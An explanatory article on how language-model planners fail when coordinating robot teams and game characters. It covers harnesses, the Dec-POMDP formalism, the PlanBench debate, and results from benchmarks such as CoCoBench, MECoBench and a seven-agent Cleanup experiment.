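# How language models fail as planners for teams of robots and game characters

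## What does a language model do when it plans for several robots or game characters?

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Since 2022, researchers have also used language models to decide what robots and game characters should do. For example, when a person asks for the groceries to be put in the fridge, the model receives the request with a description of the kitchen and writes the next step for each robot, which other software then carries out. The model is called the *planner*. The physical robots, simulated robots or game characters it directs are called *embodied agents* because they act in a space where objects have locations and a closed door can block the way.

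Planners fail in a few recurring ways. They ignore a goal or fact in their instructions, repeat an action that achieves nothing, send an agent to the wrong place or object, and produce plans that read well but cannot work. How often they fail depends heavily on the model, so a failure rate is of little use unless the model is named.

Some of the difficulty comes from having a body. *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (Li, An and colleagues, 2025) compares robots with the agents in text-only tests such as social deduction games, where an action is usually a symbolic event that always succeeds and the agents usually have full information. A robot's action takes time, depends on what its cameras picked up, and can clash with what another robot is doing at the same moment.

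### The planning loop

*VagueBench* (2026) reduces planning and acting to two alternating functions. The first is the language model, which takes the instruction, the current observation and the history so far, and returns a plan. The second runs that plan in the world and returns a new observation and a longer history.

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the planner lacks any information the prompt leaves out. The planner therefore depends a good deal on the *harness*, the program around the model that builds the prompt, carries out the model's choice and reports the result. *MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a household benchmark, has a harness for teams of up to five agents. One pass through it goes as follows.

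The prompt opens with a goal. In one task the team must put a magazine, a toy, a book, two remote controls and a board game on the coffee table. By default the harness adds hints about what each object looks like and where it might be (the toy could be on the bathroom counter or on the sofa). The prompt then gives the observation, which is four camera views (front, back, left and right) joined into one strip. A model that takes images as well as text is a *multimodal model*, abbreviated in papers as VLM or MLLM. Other systems give the planner text instead. The system in *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) runs an object detector over the camera image, builds a map from the result and fills in sentence templates. A text-only planner gets no information about the scene beyond what such software includes in the description.

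Next, the harness adds a record of what has happened so far. In the prompt for writing messages, Liu and colleagues include the recent dialogue, the objects in the agent's hands, progress on the task, feedback on the last action, and a memory note that the model keeps rewriting. The action history in that prompt lists only successful actions. A failed action appears in the feedback at the next step, and after that it stays in the prompt only if an agent wrote it into the memory note or mentioned it in a message.

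Each agent may now send a message to the others or stay silent, and then it picks an action. Write $x_t^i$ for what agent $i$ has to go on at step $t$ (the goal, the hints, its camera views, its past actions and its memory) and $d_t$ for the recent dialogue. In the scheme of Liu and colleagues, the agent first computes a message $m_t^i$ and then an action $a_t^i$:

$$m_t^i = f_{\text{talk}}(x_t^i, d_t)$$

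$$a_t^i = f_{\text{act}}(x_t^i, m_t^1, \dots, m_t^N, A)$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents, so the second function receives every message the team has just sent. $A$ is the list of allowed actions. Both functions are the same language model with different prompts.

The allowed actions are *skills*, which are named high-level actions such as "walk to the kitchen", "grab", "open" and "put on". Zhang and colleagues found that language models are effective at high-level planning but poor at low-level control, and most systems divide the work accordingly. The language model chooses a skill, and a *controller*, which may be a path-finding program or a separately trained policy, turns it into movement.

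Before an agent acts, the harness must match the planner's words to a particular object, a step called *grounding*. If the planner writes "grab the magazine" and two magazines are in view, the harness has to select one. Liu and colleagues do this with a separate decoding stage that matches the phrase against the labelled objects in the image. The harness then checks the action's *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before it can work. For example, an agent can hold at most two objects, cannot open a cupboard with both hands full, and cannot grab an object it cannot see. If two agents reach for the same object at once, the simulator randomly chooses which one gets it, and the other does nothing for that step. A *legal plan* is one in which every action passes such checks when it is executed, whether or not the plan achieves the goal.

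Finally, the simulator returns feedback, the harness updates the history, and the loop repeats until the team finishes or runs out of steps. In tasks where all agents can enter every room, the whole team shares 60 steps, so each member of a pair gets 30. The usual score is the *success rate*, the share of episodes in which the team achieves every part of the goal.

### One planner for the team, or one for each agent

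In *centralised planning*, one model receives all agents' observations and assigns all their actions. In *decentralised planning*, each agent has its own planner with its own observations, and the planners may or may not exchange messages. Li and colleagues describe the usual trade-off between the two. A central coordinator can optimise for the whole team, but it becomes a bottleneck as the team grows, and if it fails, everything stops. Separate planners avoid both problems but must stay consistent with each other.

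Planning can also be partly centralised. *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2023) compared a centralised planner, a decentralised one and two hybrids on simulated warehouse tasks with 4 to 32 robots, using GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The best was a hybrid in which a central model proposed every robot's next action and each robot's own model could object. Turn-taking dialogue without a central model did worst, partly because the models kept restating what others had said.

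A planner described as "centralised" may also lack full information about what the team can see. In the basic version of MECoBench, the leader plans from its own camera views and the other agents' written reports, so it can miss an object that a worker saw but did not mention. Only one variant also gives the leader the other agents' images.

### The formal model

Researchers write this kind of problem down as a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the actions taken in it. "Partially observable" means that no agent need receive the whole state, and "decentralised" that each agent chooses for itself. In the version that Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, use, the problem has seven parts:

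$$(\mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{O}^i\}, \{\mathcal{A}^i\}, \Omega, P, R, \gamma)$$

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, each a full account of where everything is.
- $\mathcal{O}^i$ and $\mathcal{A}^i$ are the observations agent $i$ can receive and the actions it can take.
- $\Omega(s, i)$ gives the observation that agent $i$ receives when the world is in state $s$.
- $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ is the probability that the world moves to state $s'$ after the agents take the joint action $\mathbf{a}$, one action each.
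- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is a reward that the whole team shares.
- $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

The task is to find a policy $\pi^i$ for each agent so that the policies together maximise the expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. Zhang and colleagues extend the model to include communication. In their version, sending a message is an action that takes time, and received messages are part of the observation.

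*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) defines a local policy as a rule that maps one agent's own history of observations to its next action, so the action can't depend on anything that only a teammate saw. When a language model is the planner, the prompt serves as that history, usually in shortened form. A model that hasn't been trained on the task also never receives the reward function $R$, so it has to work out what counts as progress from a goal stated in words.

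*Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that if a central controller receives every agent's private information, planning for the team becomes a single-agent problem, a POMDP. Without such a controller, planning is much harder. Bernstein and colleagues proved that for two or more agents, deciding whether a joint policy of a given quality exists is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, which rules out any polynomial-time algorithm. Their proof gives each of two agents a square on a large grid and has each name a tile for its square. Neither agent knows the other's square, yet their tiles must fit together for every pair of squares they could have been given. The theorem concerns exact solutions in the worst case, so two robots may still be able to lay a table together. But it explains why people settle for approximate planners, such as language models.

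### Where the approach came from

Early systems, since superseded, established the basic loop. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 and Codex a task name such as "make breakfast" and one worked example, with no further training. The plans were plausible, but only 18% could run in a household simulator. Some used words the simulator did not recognise; others skipped a step, such as opening the fridge before taking out the milk. Huang and colleagues then replaced each phrase the model produced with the closest permitted action and let the model continue from there. Together with a better choice of example, this raised the share of runnable plans to 79%. Human judges found the new plans somewhat less correct, so part of the gain came from actions that were permitted but not what the task needed.

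Later the same year a Google team attacked the gap from the robot's side. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, start from a spilled drink: a language model may suggest a vacuum cleaner to a robot that has none. Their system, SayCan, scores every skill the robot has by multiplying two probabilities:

$$\text{score} = p(\text{useful next step} \mid \text{instruction}) \times p(\text{skill succeeds} \mid \text{current state})$$

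SayCan chooses a robot's next skill by multiplying two scores. The language model scores how useful each skill would be, and a function learned from the robot's experience estimates how likely the skill is to succeed. Suppose "pick up the sponge" gets 0.6 for usefulness but 0.1 for success, because no sponge is in view, while "find a sponge" gets 0.3 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. On 101 tasks with a real robot, this weighting nearly doubled performance over versions without it. However, after each step SayCan added the chosen skill to the language model's text whether or not the skill had worked, so a failure could affect the next choice only through the success estimate.

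Work on planning for several robots followed within about a year, and the systems differ in how much the plan can change once the robots start moving. *SMART-LLM* (Kannan, Venkatesh and Min, 2023) planned everything in advance. One model split the instruction into sub-tasks, grouped robots whose combined skills covered each one, and wrote the assignment as program code for the robots to run. *RoCo* (Mandi, Jain and Song) gave each robot arm its own GPT-4 and let the models discuss the next move. Software then checked that the proposal was correctly formatted, within the arms' reach and free of collisions, and sent any error back for more discussion before an arm moved. CoELA (Zhang and colleagues) gave each agent a separate planner that chose from a list of currently available actions and decided at each step whether sending a message was worth the time.

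In *LLaMAR* (2024), Orozco, Navak and colleagues returned to a central planner and divided its work into four roles: proposing sub-tasks, choosing actions, explaining and correcting failures, and verifying what the team has finished. They reported a success rate 30% higher than other language-model planners of the time. *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI* (2026) describes an overall shift from planning once to revising the plan during execution. It calls the result still brittle because the planner depends on noisy perception, incomplete memory and imperfect estimates of what the robot can do.

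### The test worlds

Nearly all the measurements come from simulators and games, and five of these appear repeatedly. VirtualHome is a household simulator that represents activities as sequences of steps, such as walking to a room, opening a fridge and grabbing an object. MECoBench runs on it. AI2-THOR, used by SMART-LLM and LLaMAR, is another household simulator, with photorealistic rooms. In Overcooked, two cooks put onions in a pot, plate the soup and deliver it, and in some kitchens they can finish a soup only by passing things over a counter. Minecraft is a commercial game about gathering materials and building with blocks, which benchmarks such as TeamCraft and VillagerBench adapt for teams. Cleanup has seven agents, a river that gets dirty and an orchard whose apples regrow only while the river is clean enough. Agents earn reward for eating apples but none directly for cleaning the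 river.

### A failing case: seven agents and a dirty river

In August 2026, Mao and Perrault put a small language model, Qwen3-4B, in charge of all seven Cleanup agents. It has about 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and they used it as released, with no training on the game. At every step, it had to answer with one letter from A to I. The letters stood for moving, turning left or right, doing nothing, firing a beam at other players, and firing a beam that cleans dirt.

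At the first step of one episode, an agent stood at column 14, row 9, facing west. The prompt included this information, along with the river's direction (north) and the number of visible patches of dirt (13). The nearest two patches were at (13, 5) and (15, 5), four rows up and one column to either side. A sensible opening would be to turn right to face north, walk closer if the dirt was out of range, and then fire the cleaning beam. The model labelled the situation "river_dirty" but chose to fire without turning, so the beam went west into open sand.

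Mao and Perrault counted the model's choices across all 5,250 calls, which covered seven agents for 150 steps in each of five episodes. The model chose the cleaning beam 95.8% of the time and did nothing the other 4.2%. It never chose any of the remaining seven actions, so no agent ever moved or turned, and the teams collected no apples.

This trace shows all four recurring failures. The model disregarded its own facing direction, which was given a few words away from the dirt's coordinates. It was in an *action loop*, repeating the same action without progress, from the first step to the last. Its action hit sand instead of dirt, so it never connected the word "clean" to the place that needed cleaning. The choice was also plausible, because the river was dirty, the label was correct, and a dirty river needs cleaning. A reader who saw only the two lines of output would see nothing wrong.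 These are four descriptions of the same behaviour and need not have four causes. A benchmark that counts repeated actions and one that counts wrong targets would both record this episode, under different names.

The cause is less clear. Mao and Perrault call the misdirected shot "spatial hallucination", meaning that the model picks an action without checking its preconditions. Trouble with compass directions would explain shots that miss, but not why the model also chose the cleaning beam when the prompt reported no visible dirt. Mao and Perrault attribute the repetition to the model's existing bias towards the letter whose name suggests cleaning whenever the river is the subject. That seems likely, though the answer format may also have contributed, since the model chose a letter without first writing any reasoning.

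The set-up also made planning unusually hard. Because its only actions were raw moves and turns, the model had to do the controller's work as well as the planning, whereas a skill such as "walk to the river" would have handled the turning. Mao and Perrault later offered the model menus of feasible higher-level options and trained it on them. The model was also small, at 4 billion parameters, and Mao and Perrault's experiments include nothing larger. By comparison, Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini, as a single agent choosing among skills in VirtualHome, completed 90.6% of tasks when the prompt listed where the objects might be and 32.3% without that list.

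## How can a plan look right and still be wrong?

GPT-4o had to plan how a simulated robot would collect leaves in a sack. It chose to carry the sack from leaf to leaf, which saves walking back each time. But the robot had only one arm, so it could not hold the sack and pick up a leaf at the same time. Onishchenko, Kovalev and Panov (2025), who report the case in *LookPlanGraph*, say the plan would have been ideal for a robot with two hands. Someone reading the plan could not spot the mistake without knowing that the robot had one arm.

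### Five tests of a plan

A plan can pass some of the following tests and fail others:

- It reads sensibly to a person who looks it over.
- Software can parse it, because every step names a known action and known objects in the expected format.
- Every action is legal at the moment the agent reaches it.
- The goal holds at the end.
- The effort is reasonable, meaning that the plan is not much longer than it has to be.

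Only the first is a matter of opinion. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, give exact definitions for the rest. Let $s_0$ be the initial state, $G$ the set of states in which the goal holds, and $\gamma(s, a)$ the state that results from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Where the preconditions of $a$ do not hold, $\gamma$ is undefined. Checking a plan $a_1, \dots, a_T$ means computing, one step at a time,

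$$s_t = \gamma(s_{t-1}, a_t).$$

If every $s_t$ exists, the plan is legal. If $s_T$ is also in $G$, the plan is *valid*. A valid plan's effort score is the length of the shortest valid plan divided by the plan's own length, so a ten-step plan scores 0.8 if the shortest valid plan has eight steps.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues wrote 50 tasks in plain English, such as stacking blocks, delivering parcels and assigning hospital beds, each with a hidden formal model for checking the answers. They ran four older models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each) with six prompting methods. Only 1.3% of the answers to solvable tasks failed to parse. Depending on the prompting method, 46% to 64% of the plans contained an illegal action, and these made up 89% of all failed plans. Legal plans that missed the goal were much rarer, at 2.5% to 9%. Successful plans were usually as short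 as possible.

The same models did worse when they acted one step at a time. GPT-4o's best result fell from 77.5% of solvable tasks to 40%. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that the environment didn't cause the drop, since an agent could always write the whole plan first and then carry it out. The agents could ask for the current state at any point, but they did so before only 7.3% of their actions. An illegal action ended the episode, which is a harsher rule than most simulators have.

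Ten of the tasks had no solution. The models correctly said so in 32 of 360 attempts, and in nearly all the others they produced a plan or started acting.

Long plans are hard to keep legal because one illegal step makes the whole plan illegal. If each step is legal with probability 0.98, independently of the others, a plan of 20 steps is legal with probability $0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$. Stronger models have a similar problem with long lists of requirements. In *PlanningBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 at a very high reasoning setting passed 92.35% of the individual checks on average, but only 63.17% of its plans passed all of them.

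### Why sensible wording comes easily

In its basic training, a language model learns to give high probability to each next word of existing text. The quantity that training increases is

$$\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

where $w_t$ is the word at position $t$. The function $\gamma$ does not appear in it. Training discourages an illegal step only to the extent that such steps are rare in the text, and text written for people leaves out a lot of what people fill in for themselves. Instructions for making breakfast tell the reader to get the milk and don't mention opening the fridge, which is the step that GPT-3 and Codex also skipped in 2022. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, report that several researchers trace basic reasoning failures partly to this objective, because it rewards completing familiar patterns over deliberate reasoning.

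We can test this explanation by changing the words of a problem but not its structure. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, did this with Blocksworld, a standard toy problem in which a hand moves labelled blocks one at a time until the stacks match a target. They renamed the terms that describe the state (such as "on-table" and "clear") and kept every rule and every shortest plan the same. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the usual names to 40.0% with all of them replaced. The language model they tested never declined to answer, but it wrote more malformed or illegal steps. A program that computed $\gamma$ would have scored the same both times, so some of the model's success depended on familiar vocabulary. It must also have relied on something else, because 40% of its plans were still valid after the renaming.

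### The PlanBench debate

A group at Arizona State University had been making a stronger version of this argument for years. The best-known part of its 2022 benchmark, PlanBench, is a set of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and solutions of 2 to 16 steps. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that the best conventional language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of them. No conventional model reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same problems under disguised names.

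They concluded that these models work by *approximate retrieval*, producing text that resembles solutions they have seen without working out what each action does. Their best evidence is a follow-up in which the prompt explained how to translate the disguised names back. Language models translate well, so a model that could combine translation with planning should have recovered most of the lost accuracy, but GPT-4 reached only 10%. The group recommended letting language models propose plans and having separate software verify them. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) still describes the models' planning ability as contested and cites this recommendation.

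The same 2024 paper contained the first serious evidence against the group's position. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early *reasoning model* (one trained to write out long working before it answers), solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. Valmeekam and colleagues accepted that o1 seemed to be an approximate reasoner rather than a retriever. But it solved 23.6% of the problems that needed at least 20 steps, and when given 100 problems with impossible goals, it wrote a full plan for 54. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) describes such models as much better at generating plans but still fallible.

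Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, replied with much harder problems, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. They compared language models with classical planners, programs that search systematically through possible states. In results since updated with newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 tasks and the best classical planner solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. When they replaced every name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, but GPT-5 dropped to 152.

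Gemini's written reasoning shows that it regularly recognised four of the eight domains through the disguise. Having seen these puzzles before may have helped it there, as a defender of the retrieval view could argue. But recognition can't explain the results in the other four domains, which it never identified. Corrêa and colleagues looked at those four and found that Gemini solved only 4, 1, 1 and 1 fewer tasks when they were disguised.

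The claim that language models cannot plan is therefore out of date for strong reasoning models, at least on problems stated entirely in text. But they can still do worse than classical planners, and they don't guarantee that a plan is valid. On 45 tasks about planetary rovers, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 16, while the best classical planner solved 34. Models also plan much better when they reason before answering. In *BANGLAPLAN* (October 2026), a test of planning under constraints in Bangla, three models that reasoned first matched the correct answer 80.3% to 98.7% of the time, with GPT-6.1 Sol at the top. No set-up that answered directly got above 30.9%. A harness that requires an immediate answer, like the one-letter format in the Cleanup experiment, loses that advantage.

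Valid plans can still waste effort. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, asked Gemini 3 Pro to dig certain blocks out of towers and stack them. When each wanted block is in its own tower and the bottom block of the new stack already stands on the table, the shortest plan has

$$\sum_b 2\,d(b) + 2(k-1)$$

steps, where $d(b)$ is the number of blocks on top of wanted block $b$ and $k$ is the number of wanted blocks. With two wanted blocks under three and two others, that is $6 + 4 + 2 = 12$. Gemini found shortest plans for some problems with over 100 wanted blocks. With two wanted blocks in every tower, it solved about 58% of the problems but only 10% in the fewest steps, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% too long. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that it falls back on a cruder way of clearing the towers when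 the simple method no longer applies.

### CoCoBench: the same tests for a team

A team adds new ways to fail. Two agents may do the same chore, or one may shut a cupboard that the other still needs. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoBench*, built 897 household tasks in AI2-THOR for teams of two to four agents and ran 11 multimodal models on them. Besides the success rate, each task has a score from 0 to 1 for one kind of coordination:

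- *Task allocation* covers chores that agents can do in parallel, such as putting away different groceries. The score is $\min(1, M^*/M)$, where $M$ is the time the team took and $M^*$ the time of a reference plan.
- *Sequential ordering* covers tasks with a fixed order, such as closing a cabinet only after everything is inside. The score is $p_{\text{legal}}(1 - v/n)$, where $n$ is the number of operations whose order matters and $v$ the number of ordering violations. The factor $p_{\text{legal}}$ is 1 if the whole run was legal and 0.5 otherwise.
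- *Mutual exclusion* covers sharing a single tool, such as the only knife. The score is $(1 - c/a)\min(1, M^*/L)$, with $c$ collisions in $a$ attempts to use the tool and $L$ steps taken in all.
- *Handoff coordination* covers passing objects across an intermediate surface. The score is $1 - \min(1, (o+w)/h)$, where $h$ counts successful handoffs, $o$ the times the surface overflowed and $w$ the times an agent waited at an empty one.

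One illegal step anywhere in a run halves the team's ordering score. Suppose a team carries out 10 ordered operations with 1 violation. Its score is $1 - 1/10 = 0.9$ if every step is legal, but $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ if the run includes an illegal step.

The table gives success rates in per cent, with the coordination score in parentheses, for a central planner that receives images.

| Model | Allocation | Exclusion | Ordering | Handoff | All tasks |
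|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 57.3 (0.63) | 96.5 (1.00) | 90.2 (0.96) | 94.2 (0.99) | 84.8 (0.90) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 (0.50) | 93.9 (0.99) | 94.7 (1.00) | 85.7 (0.99) | 78.5 (0.87) |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 78.4 (0.57) | 88.3 (0.96) | 61.8 (0.79) | 47.8 (0.45) | 69.1 (0.70) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.4 (0.48) | 75.7 (0.93) | 47.1 (0.71) | 40.6 (0.70) | 63.1 (0.71) |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 71.6 (0.64) | 93.5 (0.99) | 3.6 (0.44) | 61.6 (0.77) | 57.6 (0.71) |
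| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.3 (0.61) | 17.0 (0.77) | 37.8 (0.65) | 2.7 (0.48) | 36.7 (0.63) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 81.7 (0.66) | 10.9 (0.59) | 30.7 (0.60) | 12.9 (0.18) | 33.6 (0.51) |
| Cosmos3-Nano-16B | 79.8 (0.89) | 1.7 (0.86) | 37.8 (0.64) | 0.9 (0.44) | 29.5 (0.75) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95.0 (0.91) | 1.3 (0.73) | 4.9 (0.45) | 0.0 (0.18) | 24.6 (0.57) |
| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 78.0 (0.78) | 3.5 (0.35) | 2.7 (0.42) | 6.2 (0.18) | 22.1 (0.43) |
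| InternVL3.5-8B | 53.7 (0.45) | 0.0 (0.56) | 1.3 (0.41) | 0.0 (0.26) | 13.4 (0.42) |

The coordination score can be misleading without the success rate. Cosmos3-Nano-16B scored 0.86 on tool-sharing tasks but finished only 1.7% of them. Fewer collisions and shorter runs raise the score, and a team that stops early can have both. By contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 finished 89.4% of the allocation tasks but scored 0.48, roughly what a team gets for taking twice as long as the reference plan.

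The allocation results are strange because allocation looks like the easiest kind of task. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, succeeded in 95.0% of these tasks, while GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 57.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 38.1%. Chen and colleagues do not explain this, but their appendix contains some clues. About 70% of Opus's failures in the whole benchmark were allocation tasks, so its overall failure figures mostly reflect those tasks. Opus took an action before the action's preconditions held in only 11% of its failed episodes, the lowest share of any model. Its failed episodes also averaged about 38 steps, calculated from its averages of 21.2 steps over all episodes and 16.7 over successful ones. On average, the failed episodes reached 39.8% of the goal.

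Opus mostly kept taking permitted actions that did not finish the job. This could be a real weakness at dividing chores, but both strong models did well on ordering tasks, where agents also have to divide the carrying. Another possible cause is a mismatch between these models and the harness. Reading the actions in a few dozen failed episodes would probably show which explanation is right.

### Legal failures and illegal successes

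Opus produced a legal run in 96.3% of episodes and succeeded in 78.5%, so in at least 17.8% of episodes it broke no rule but still missed the goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 63.1% of episodes but produced a legal run in only 47.2%, so at least 15.9% of its episodes succeeded despite an illegal step. That is a quarter of its successes. Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3-VL-8B also succeeded more often than they produced legal runs (69.1% against 56.7%, and 24.6% against 13.0%).

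A run that includes an illegal action can still succeed because the simulator reports the failed action and lets the planner try something else. How much this matters depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. In AI2-THOR, it uses up a step. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues end the episode at the first illegal action because, in a deployed system, one could be unsafe or physically impossible. Under that rule, Haiku's success rate could not exceed 47.2%.

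Weaker models also failed earlier, by not giving a usable answer. For open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), 17.5% of episodes ended because the model did not follow the answer protocol, compared with 1.0% for proprietary models.

### What the planner could read without looking

Chen and colleagues also tested the models without images. On a balanced set of 240 tasks, averaged over four models, the success rate was 42.3% without images and 40.6% with them. The text of the CoCoBench prompt supplies most of what a camera would, so this result doesn't show that household planners can do without vision. At every step, the prompt includes a numbered menu of actions built from the simulator's own records, with entries such as "pick up the CreditCard". It also lists what each agent is holding and which parts of the goal are complete. The "find" skill takes an agent straight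 to the object. That leaves the models to decide which agent does what and when. In MECoBench, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell by nearly two-thirds when the prompt no longer listed where objects might be.

Chen and colleagues compared centralised and decentralised planning on the same 240 tasks. A central planner succeeded in 48.0% of episodes, separate planners with messages in 39.6%, and separate planners without messages in 36.7%. They attribute the central planner's higher success rate to its access to every agent's observations and history. But the central planner also had the advantage of choosing an action for one agent at a time, while the separate planners chose simultaneously and read each other's messages only in the next round. Two agents with separate planners could therefore reach for the same knife, a conflict the central planner avoided by design. The experiment does not separate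 the effect of choosing actions in turn from the effect of having more information.

Across all 11 models, success fell slightly, from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, and most of the decline came from the weaker models.

### Errors about shapes and bodies

A list of legal actions can't help with facts that its rules leave out. In *Prime the search*, Lee, Joo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo plan for a simulated robot that moves objects with one arm among obstacles. Their system, STaLM, asks the model for several plans, then uses motion-planning software to look for a grasp and path for every step. If no plan works, STaLM searches for alternatives, starting from the failed plans.

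The failed plans fell into three types. In a *precondition violation*, the plan breaks a rule in the prompt, for example by taking a plate through a closed door. In plans with *partially achieved goals*, every action works but some goals are not met. One such plan met four of six. The third type is a *lack of 3D spatial understanding*. In two of the problems, a large grill had to go onto a counter last because it left no room for anything else, but GPT-4 Turbo often put it there first.

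The definition of legality doesn't handle the grill plan well, because $\gamma$ is only as good as the facts behind it. The prompt listed which objects blocked which but didn't describe their shapes, so a checker with the same facts could approve the plan, and only the motion planner would detect the problem. The motion planner can also fail on a good plan, because it stops after a fixed number of random tries. Lee and colleagues found cases where GPT-4 Turbo discarded a good plan that only needed more tries.

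LookPlanGraph, the system behind the leaf-collecting plan, keeps a map of the scene and uses it to repair small errors in plans. If a plan takes an apple from a closed container without opening it first, the software adds that step. On 29 office tasks, switching this repair off cut success from 62% to 24%, so a large share of the plans were only a step or so away from working. Adding a step couldn't fix the sack plan, because its whole approach assumed a second hand.

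Onishchenko and colleagues describe another plan that no rule about legal actions could have caught. The task was to prepare an emergency backpack with an inhaler, a water bottle and a pair of shears. The scene contained no distracting objects, but the model packed only the inhaler and the water bottle. It left out the shears on the grounds that they weren't relevant to emergencies.

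## Why do planners ignore goals and instructions they were given?

The model that packed the emergency backpack had taken in the shears, because it gave a reason for leaving them out. Without that reason, nobody could tell from the half-packed bag what had gone wrong. The model might have skipped the last item on the list, or concluded that it had packed the shears already. The distinction matters because a repair for one cause may do nothing for another. At least five causes can produce the same visible neglect:

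- *A dropped condition.* The instruction has several parts and one never enters the plan. It is missing from the first step onwards although the prompt contains it, and a request for that part alone succeeds.
- *A goal or fact lost from memory.* Early actions respect it and later ones don't. The saved prompts show the step at which it disappeared, and putting it back restores the behaviour.
- *A habit or salient object that overrides the text.* The agent does much the same thing when the instruction changes and the scene stays as it was.
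- *A rule read but not applied.* The rule is in the prompt at the very step where the planner breaks it, and the planner can state it correctly if asked.
- *A false belief that the goal is met.* The planner stops or moves on and reports success, while an object is still in the wrong place.

A video of the robot can't separate these causes. That takes the saved prompts, and usually a second run with one thing changed.

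Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, sort failures into seven causes and illustrate two of them with the same mistake. A robot told to put a block in the "mismatching" bowl puts it in the bowl of the same colour. In one place they say the model failed to interpret the word "mismatching", and in another that it assumed the task was the usual matching one. Rewording the request would help to tell these explanations apart. If told to put the red block in the blue bowl, a model that had misunderstood "mismatching" should succeed, whereas one with a habit of matching colours may still choose the red bowl.

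### Longer tasks

A planner is more likely to leave something out when it is asked to do more. Wang and colleagues tested this with two simulated robot arms and three cubes (red, blue and green). The model had four actions: return to the starting position, move a gripper to a given pose, close it, and open it. The prompt gave the cubes' positions, and the model wrote its whole plan before anything moved. Longer tasks combined more sub-tasks, and a person judged whether each run succeeded. The table gives the average success rate (%) over three runs.

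| Model | Shortest tasks | Second length | Third length | Longest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 92.6 | 40.7 | 25.9 | 7.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 96.3 | 25.9 | 11.1 | 3.7 |

GPT-5-mini's success rate falls more steeply than it would if each sub-task carried the same small risk. If tasks of the second length have two sub-tasks, and each succeeds independently 92.6% of the time, the model should complete $0.926^2 \approx 86\%$ of them. It completed 41%, so combining the sub-tasks must add difficulty. In one of the published traces, the right arm picks up a cube, moves to the next one and tries to grasp it while still holding the first.

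Wang and colleagues then had a language model read the failed runs and assign causes. For the robot arms, it attributed 94.9% of 78 failures to planning errors, leaving four for forgetting, misread instructions and all other causes. Judging by these labels, robots seem rarely to fail because they neglect an instruction.

But this experiment could hardly have detected the model losing track of its goal, because the model read one short prompt and wrote one plan, with no growing history. In the same study's operating-system tasks, where the model works through a series of commands and their results, the judge attributed 25.9% of failures to instructions and 15.1% to memory limits. "Planning error" is also a broad label. It includes breaking a goal into an incomplete set of steps, which would cover a plan that leaves out one of the requested cubes.

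The labels are themselves uncertain. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. On 40 failed runs, the judge and one human annotator reached 0.84, but two human experts reached only 0.61 with each other. It's also unclear which model made the mistakes, because a caption on one of the failure charts names GPT-4o-mini where the main text has GPT-5-mini.

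Completion scores give another clue. Let $S$ be the success rate and $C$ the average share of the goal completed over all runs. Since successful runs complete everything, the failed runs must on average have completed

$$f = \frac{C - S}{1 - S}.$$

In MECoBench, Liu and colleagues report a success rate of $S = 0.906$ and a completion rate of $C = 0.974$ for GPT-5-mini working alone, so its failed runs completed about 72% of the task on average ($f \approx 0.72$). The tasks involve two to seven objects, so a typical failed run probably missed one or two. For Qwen3-VL-32B on tasks with seven objects, $S = 0.385$ and $C = 0.604$, so failed runs completed about 36% of the task on average ($f \approx 0.36$), or two to three of the seven objects.

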